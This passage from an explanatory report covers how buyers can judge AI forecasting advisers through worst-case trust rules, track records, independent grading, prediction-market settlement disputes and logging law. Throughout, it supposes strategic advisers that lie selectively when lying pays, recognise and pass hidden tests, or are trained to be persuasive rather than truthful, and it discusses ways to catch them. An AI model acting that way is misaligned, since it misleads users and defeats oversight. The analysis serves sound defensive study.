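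### Limiting how far advice can move the user

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, derive a rule for using an adviser that may be hostile. The user knows only the probability that the adviser will report its forecast truthfully. She assumes that if it doesn't, it will say whatever harms her most. Her best rule is to set a trusted range of forecasts. She takes any forecast inside the range at face value and combines it with what she knows herself. She treats any forecast outside the range as if it were at the nearest edge.

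The cap works because a hostile adviser does the most damage by making the user confident of something false. Suppose the manager is deciding how much extra stock to buy before a dockworkers' vote that is as likely as not to lead to a strike. If an honest adviser's forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, Dworczak and Smolin's formula gives these ranges.

| Chance that the adviser is honest | Forecasts taken at face value |
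|---|---|
| 50% or less | None; she ignores the adviser |
| 60% | 45–55% |
| 84% | 30–70% |
| 95% | 17–83% |
| 99% | 8–92% |

Before the manager saw the record, she thought there was a 60% chance that the adviser was honest and able, so the adviser could hardly have influenced her. A good record raises that chance to 84%. If the adviser now forecasts a 95% chance of a strike, the manager should buy as much stock as she would for a 70% chance.

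When the user has only two options and no information of her own, the rule usually becomes all or nothing. Suppose an honest adviser can tell the manager which fifth of her orders have a 30% risk of a shortage and which have a 2.5% risk. At $20,000 per shortage and $3,000 per switch, moving a high-risk order saves her $3,000 on average, and moving a low-risk one wastes $2,500. Spread over all orders, an honest adviser saves her $600 per order compared with never switching. A hostile adviser that recommends exactly the wrong switches costs her $2,000. Following the advice is therefore worthwhile in the worst case only if

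```
(chance of honesty) × 600  >  (1 − chance of honesty) × 2,000
```

which requires a chance of honesty above 77%. At 60%, she should ignore the adviser, and at 84%, she should follow it. The good record justifies relying on the adviser for weekly orders, even though it also slightly raised the probability that the adviser is strategic.

An adviser can be useful at much lower odds of honesty if the question has many possible answers. Suppose one of ten suppliers will fail. The adviser knows which one, but there is only a 20% chance that the adviser is honest. If a dishonest adviser would name one of the other nine at random, the named supplier has a 20% chance of failing, compared with about 9% for each of the others. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with enough variety in the adviser's information, the threshold for useful advice can fall as low as one divided by the number of possible states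 of the world.

The drawback of this rule is that the manager will treat an honest adviser's 95% warning as 70% even when the adviser has good grounds for it. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that users seek other evidence when a forecast is extreme. In their radiology example, a hospital uses a model's middling cancer probabilities as reported but doesn't treat a near-certain result as decisive without further tests or another doctor's judgement.

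Assuming that the adviser is hostile is also too pessimistic for most vendors, which want to sell something without harming their customers. The incompetent advisers in the remaining 16% aren't hostile either. The model also covers a single decision with a known probability of honesty, so the manager has to estimate that probability for her current question. The 84% she got from weekly deliveries would be too high for a five-year contract that might earn the vendor $200,000.

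### Why a good record still helps

The manager's biggest worry at the start was that the adviser was incompetent, and the record cut the probability of that from 30% to about 2%. This reduction matters even if deception would be worse. A buyer who ignored records because strategic advisers can fake honesty would still face a 30% chance of getting an adviser that knows nothing.

A public record also gives a strategic vendor more to lose. In the earlier example, lying was unprofitable only if the vendor had at least 50 weeks of business left with the hospitals. If 400 other customers read the record and even 20 would leave after a proven deception, the vendor would risk 21 contracts, and a $5,000 lie with a 10% risk of exposure would be unprofitable with only about two and a half weeks left. This protection weakens if customers can't easily leave. Forethought calls one version of the problem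 "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on an early tool that recommends itself over its rivals, making it hard for better tools to displace it.

Splitting the record by subject makes selective lying much easier to find. Suppose the adviser that reverses one call in ten reverses all its calls on gloves and no others. It will then be wrong about gloves 80% of the time instead of 20%, and about four glove calls will typically give 20-to-one evidence of lying, compared with 285 calls in the pooled record. If the manager checks ten subjects, she should demand stronger evidence, but six or seven glove calls would usually be enough.

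She should also group decisions by what the vendor could gain from them. The strategic adviser in the Bayesian example passed as often as the honest one because nothing in its record made deception worthwhile. Suppose the record instead includes large contracts, and there is a 50% chance that a strategic adviser would have been tempted into spoiling it. Its chance of a good record then falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and the probability that an adviser with a good record is strategic falls from 14% to 7.5%. This also helps honest advisers, because the probability that an adviser with a good record is honest rises to 90%.

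### When outcomes come too late or never

The hospitals sign very few five-year contracts, so the manager can't wait for a track record on them. She can ask the adviser to log what it expects along the way, such as whether the supplier will raise its prices by more than 5% in the first year or lose its largest other customer. If those forecasts are wrong, she has an early reason to doubt the rest. Sempere warns that short-term proxies bring their own problems, and a strategic adviser could forecast them all correctly while misleading her about the contract. She can also ask the adviser to predict what a different group of forecasters will say about the long-range question in a year. That gives her a score sooner, but it rewards agreement with the group, which may be wrong.

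Developers could test a forecasting method over long periods without waiting for the outcomes. Forethought suggests training language models only on text from before a strict historical cutoff. A model trained on text from before 2000 could forecast the following 20 years, and testers could score its forecasts the same day. This would test the method more than the adviser being sold, whose newer model knows about those years, but it would still show whether accuracy on one-year forecasts correlates with accuracy on 20-year forecasts.

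Games let researchers observe what would have happened if a decision had been different, which they can't do in the real world. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, then score a system's predictions about what a decision caused. The game is much simpler than the real world, and the researchers hope mainly to learn how far accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

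None of these methods shows how an adviser will behave when it can gain by lying. To test that, a tester needs realistic cases in which lying seems to benefit the adviser and the tester secretly knows the right answer. Dworczak and Smolin cite a model of this idea, in which the user limits the AI's memory so that it can't tell whether a task is real or part of a test. If one in five tempting cases is a test, an adviser that lies in all of them has an 89% chance of getting caught within ten such cases, but an adviser that recognises the tests will pass them all.

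Some questions, such as whether a digital mind is conscious, will never have an outcome to score. Forethought is most concerned about AI advice on conceptual questions like this, because people are bad at telling whether an explanation clarifies something or is merely satisfying. If developers train systems on answers that users find helpful, they may get persuasive systems instead of truthful ones. Forethought recommends opening a tool's internal processes to inspection so that outsiders can settle disputes about whether it deserves trust. Inspectors could check, for example, whether the developer trained the system toward a particular answer, but they would still have to judge the argument itself.

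For the glove contract, the manager can check the adviser's sources, ask who pays the vendor, and ask the same question of a second adviser that uses a different model and has no stake in the supplier. She can also negotiate a right to leave after one year. She would then depend on a one-year forecast instead of a five-year one, and could use that year's prices and deliveries to decide whether to stay.

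## Who keeps and grades the log, and how people use it

Suppose the glove truck reaches the hospitals' warehouse at 16:50 on a Friday, but the staff don't scan the cartons until Monday. The resolution rule counts only cartons scanned by 17:00 on Friday, so the delivery counts as missed. An adviser that gave a 5% risk of a missed delivery scores 0.90 instead of 0.0025. The adviser's vendor will want to appeal, and its chances of success depend on who keeps the log.

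| Keeper | Who picks the questions | Who decides the outcomes | Who pays | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer or its customers | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A forecasting platform, such as Metaculus | Mostly its staff | Its staff | Grants, sponsors and clients | The same staff |
| An independent registry | The buyer, who registers them in advance | A judge named at registration | Fees or public money | A second judge |
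| A public blockchain that reads a market, such as Foresight Arena | A curator | Whoever settles the market's bets | The contest's operator | The market's own dispute process |

A developer can start a log at almost no cost, but the developer is then grading its own AI. A platform usually has less to gain from any one result than the developer does. Metaculus enters its own bots in tournaments it grades, though it uses them as benchmarks.

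Clinical-trial registries are the closest model for an independent registry of AI advice. They preserve what researchers promised to measure but don't determine whether a drug worked, so a registry of AI advice would also need judges to grade it. If vendors paid the judges and could choose among registries, those with lenient judges would attract more business. Buyers should therefore pay the judges, or at least choose the registry.

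The hospitals can write a small version of this into their contract. They pick the questions, the warehouse's log supplies the outcomes, and a named arbitrator hears any appeal within ten days. The arbitrator sees the question and the delivery records but not the forecast. For the late scan, the arbitrator should apply the rule as written and record a miss. The hospitals can then change the rule for future orders.

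### A complete record with self-awarded grades

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, keeps its own forecasting record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Every prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the authors never edit the wording after publication. They have made 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The other nine are still open.

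The success rate depends on how a reader counts the partials, which got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% with half credit for partials, and 67% if a generous grader counts every partial as a hit. For the ten predictions from 2025, five of which were partials, counting partials as hits raises the rate from 20% to 70%.

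The authors advise readers to be suspicious of partial grades, and they publish a reason for every verdict. Outsiders can dispute a grade publicly but cannot overturn it. The authors have been strict in at least one case. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019 and have not changed the grade, although chips had become the centre of US export controls by 2022.

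The record's other weakness, which an outside grader couldn't fix, is that its predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. The authors rightly point out that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, but a reader still can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. If an independent forecaster put a probability on each prediction on the day it appeared, adding up those probabilities would give the expected number of hits.

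The scores by topic also need careful reading. With half credit, predictions about industry scored 75% and those about geopolitics 38%. But there were only four geopolitical predictions, and one more hit in place of a miss would have raised the geopolitics score to 63%.

### The people behind automatic settlement

Foresight Arena grades its contestants against Polymarket's outcomes, so nobody in the contest judges an outcome, though people still decide how Polymarket's markets settle. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that it picks questions with high trading volume over the previous 24 hours and sustained public interest, and leaves unsettled markets out of the score.

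Polymarket settles many of its questions through a service called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes UMA's process.

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours. Those who vote incorrectly lose some of the tokens they staked.

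In spring 2026, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed it in a regulatory filing on 1 June. That day, Polymarket added a note that confirmation outside the time frame didn't count. Traders challenged two "No" results, and in the final vote 98.6% of the voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

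One trader argued that the voters had no choice because they had to follow Polymarket's rules, which now included the outcome. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that two other traders sued Polymarket in July for breach of contract and deceptive practices.

Forecasters committed to their probabilities before Polymarket added the note, so the note is a poor basis for grading them, even though a market needs some cutoff for evidence or it might never pay out. Suppose an adviser had forecast 90% when the market price was 60%. Counting the sale as a "Yes" would have given it an edge of +0.15, while the official "No" gives it −0.45. In a record of 50 forecasts, that one ruling lowers the average edge by 0.012, about two-thirds of the superforecasters' measured edge on ForecastBench. A contract that reads only the payout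 can't set disputed questions apart the way a human scorekeeper could.

Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. But heavily traded markets, the kind Foresight Arena prioritizes, have produced some of the best-known disputes. One market, with over $200 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. Voters decided that the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he wore to a NATO summit weren't a suit.

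Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether AI models could do the voters' job. The best model, which could search the web but was told to use only information from before each vote, agreed with the final result in 89.6% of 259 disputes. This score measures agreement with the voters, so a model that disagreed with a bad decision would have been marked wrong. The models were much worse at predicting from a question's wording whether it would be disputed. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a scorekeeper who tries to flag ambiguous questions in advance will probably miss many of them.

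A vote can also go wrong because someone profits from it. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. UMA's process settled it as "Yes", although no qualifying agreement existed. Once the true outcome is clear, an attacker could buy 500,000 shares in the losing side at two cents each, for $10,000, and collect $500,000 if the vote wrongly favored that side. The attacker might not need many allies. In a June 2026 dispute over a $345 million market on peace with Iran, nine token holders had half the voting power (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

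Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal a vote to a reviewer, whose judgement everyone would still have to trust. Voters who backed a false outcome would lose their stake, and the stake needed to control a vote would have to be at least as large as the possible gain from cheating. In their simulation with past Polymarket data, the reward needed to attract enough voters was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets the system accepted.

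Settling by an automatic price feed avoids the vote, but traders can move the price. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a study of about 16,000 five-minute bitcoin contracts. Researchers found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement, followed by sharp price reversals. An average over a longer period would be harder to move, but someone would still have to choose the averaging rule.

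### Ratings for public figures

Forethought's December 2025 sketch of reliability tracking describes a tool that would grade public figures who never agreed to keep a log. The tool would collect a person's past statements, sample and timestamp specific claims, and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. An AI system would check the factual claims against primary sources, compare the predictions with events, and assess whether the person kept their promises. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim in their browser and could inspect how the tool had reached it.

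Forethought estimates that checking would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Checking 1,000 claims at 3,000 tokens each would take 3 million tokens, which by the essay's figures would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. That is too much for each reader to pay separately, but little if thousands of people share the rating.

Forethought suggests grading a vague claim by averaging its score over the plausible meanings. Suppose a supplier promises that deliveries will improve "soon". The rater thinks there is a 60% chance this meant "within a month", which turned out false, and a 40% chance it meant "within a quarter", which turned out true. The promise then scores 0.4. Speakers can avoid the lowest scores by staying vague, so a rating should also show how many of their claims were too vague to grade properly. The tool also has to copy statements before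 anyone deletes them.

Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps build rival tools, and it lists lawsuits as a risk. It suggests publishing the method in full and making clear that a rating is only what that method produced. This probably helps, but a false statement of fact could still lead to a defamation claim. A company could avoid many of these problems by starting with another of Forethought's suggestions, an internal tool that shows managers whose predictions have been right.

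In 2026, Forethought considered what could happen if such a tool succeeds. Someone could cause trust lock-in by building a seemingly neutral tool to promote an agenda, but Forethought thinks lock-in is perhaps more likely to start with a mediocre product that arrives first.

Staying out of the market wouldn't prevent this, since some tool will be first anyway. Forethought suggests opening tools to inspection and having organisations with good incentives but little money evaluate other people's tools. It considers forecasting one of the easier cases, because accuracy is measurable and a good tool can build up a clear record.

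Keeping the log separate from the grades would also help. If the hospitals hold their own copies of the questions, forecasts and delivery records, a second grader can recalculate every score, and the hospitals can change graders without losing the record.

### What people do with an accuracy figure

A complete record contains many mistakes, which may put users off. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed human forecasters. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite that work and compare how a model's stated accuracy and people's own experience with the model affect their trust.

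In one experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Everyone saw the same model answers, but some people read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Halfway through, each person learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy affected how often people adopted the model's answers, but the effect was smaller after they saw its actual score.

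In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues varied those results. The stated figure had at most a very small effect after people learned that the model had got only 55% right, but it still mattered after a perfect score. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own, so showing the two side by side would help them do that.

A bare accuracy percentage can mislead people even if it is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a model's help. Any stated accuracy raised their trust in the model, even 50%. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, it had almost the same effect as giving no figure. But a 2023 experiment on loan decisions, cited in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), found that stated accuracy had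 no significant effect on reliance.

Recent experiments offer little evidence that explanations help people notice an AI's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several ways of displaying AI support on reasoning puzzles. With every display, AI support raised accuracy from 25% to between 54% and 61%. When the AI was wrong, people avoided the error 37.5% of the time if they saw its probabilities and 16.2% of the time if they saw a written explanation. The differences among the displays weren't statistically significant, so showing probabilities is promising but unproven.

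*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), an experiment with 876 people, found that showing advice automatically cut the share of "I don't know" answers by about 33 percentage points. Wrong advice also lowered accuracy by 20 points, or by about 13 when accuracy was at stake. The purchasing manager could guard against these effects by writing down her own estimate, or that she has none, before she opens the adviser's.

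Seeing better-calibrated probabilities doesn't necessarily make people better forecasters. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learned to recognise blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. Only those who practised with the AI's original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. They had apparently learned to be cautious from the AI's cautious probabilities, but they became little or no better at telling the cells apart.

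Prompt feedback on outcomes has the strongest support, from the experiments by Jones and colleagues described earlier. Jones and colleagues warn that such feedback may be the exception in real life, since financial or career advice can take years to prove right or wrong. A log can still provide the feedback late, if someone brings the results back to the user. The hospitals' screen could show that "of the last 40 deliveries rated at 40%, 12 failed", next to the manager's own estimates and a simple baseline. None of these experiments tested a long, audited record shown this way, so the hospitals should check whether it improves the manager's decisions.

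### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the developers and the organisations using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review covered the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

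These logs are meant to help trace risks and monitor how a system works. The Act doesn't require them to contain a probability, a later outcome or a public timestamp. A developer could lawfully delete the entry for a five-year forecast long before anyone could score it. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured this. An adviser on glove orders probably isn't high-risk, so none of these requirements would apply to it.

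Investment advisers in the United States face much more specific rules on advertised records. Under the marketing rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an adviser that shows returns before fees must also show them after fees. It must generally give results for one, five and ten years, except for private funds, so it can't advertise only its best period. It needs policies to ensure that hypothetical results, including backtests, are relevant to their audience. It must also be able to substantiate its factual claims if the SEC asks.

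The rule also covers a situation similar to a change of model. An adviser can advertise results from a previous firm only if the people mainly responsible for them now manage accounts at the new one, and the old and new accounts are similar enough for the results to be relevant. The hospitals' vendor isn't selling investment advice, so it faces only more general rules, such as the FTC's ban on deceptive claims, but the hospitals could copy the SEC's conditions into their contract.

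### Logging confidential advice

Some questions are too sensitive for a public log. If the hospitals ask whether a rival would accept a takeover offer, even the fact that they asked is a secret. The vendor can still make a record that outsiders can rely on.

1. The adviser writes the entry with a fresh salt and gives the hospitals a copy and a numbered receipt.
2. Each week, the vendor publishes one root covering exactly 100 entries. It fills the empty places with labelled dummy entries, so outsiders can't see how many questions the hospitals asked.
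3. When the outcome is known, the hospitals record it and sign it.
4. An auditor bound to secrecy opens every entry, checks it against the published root and calculates the scores.
5. The auditor publishes only the number of forecasts and the average results for broad subjects.

The hospitals' receipts stop the vendor from passing off a bad forecast as a dummy. The auditor also has to be careful with averages, because they can reveal a single answer. If the auditor publishes an average Brier score of 0.100 for nine forecasts and then 0.139 for all ten, a reader can work out that the tenth scored 0.49, so the adviser gave a 30% chance to what then happened. The auditor can prevent this by publishing results only for large batches that don't overlap.

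Customers who don't want an auditor to read their questions could use a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the published score follows from the committed probabilities and signed outcomes without revealing either. Brier scores need only simple arithmetic, so proving them takes far less computing than proving how a language model computed its forecast. The proof can't detect a false outcome, so an auditor may still need to check a sample.

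A patient may want a medical adviser to erase a conversation. The vendor can delete the text and the salt and leave only the hash in the log. But nobody could then score the entry, and a vendor might encourage patients to erase conversations in which its advice was bad. The auditor should therefore publish the number of erased entries next to the score.
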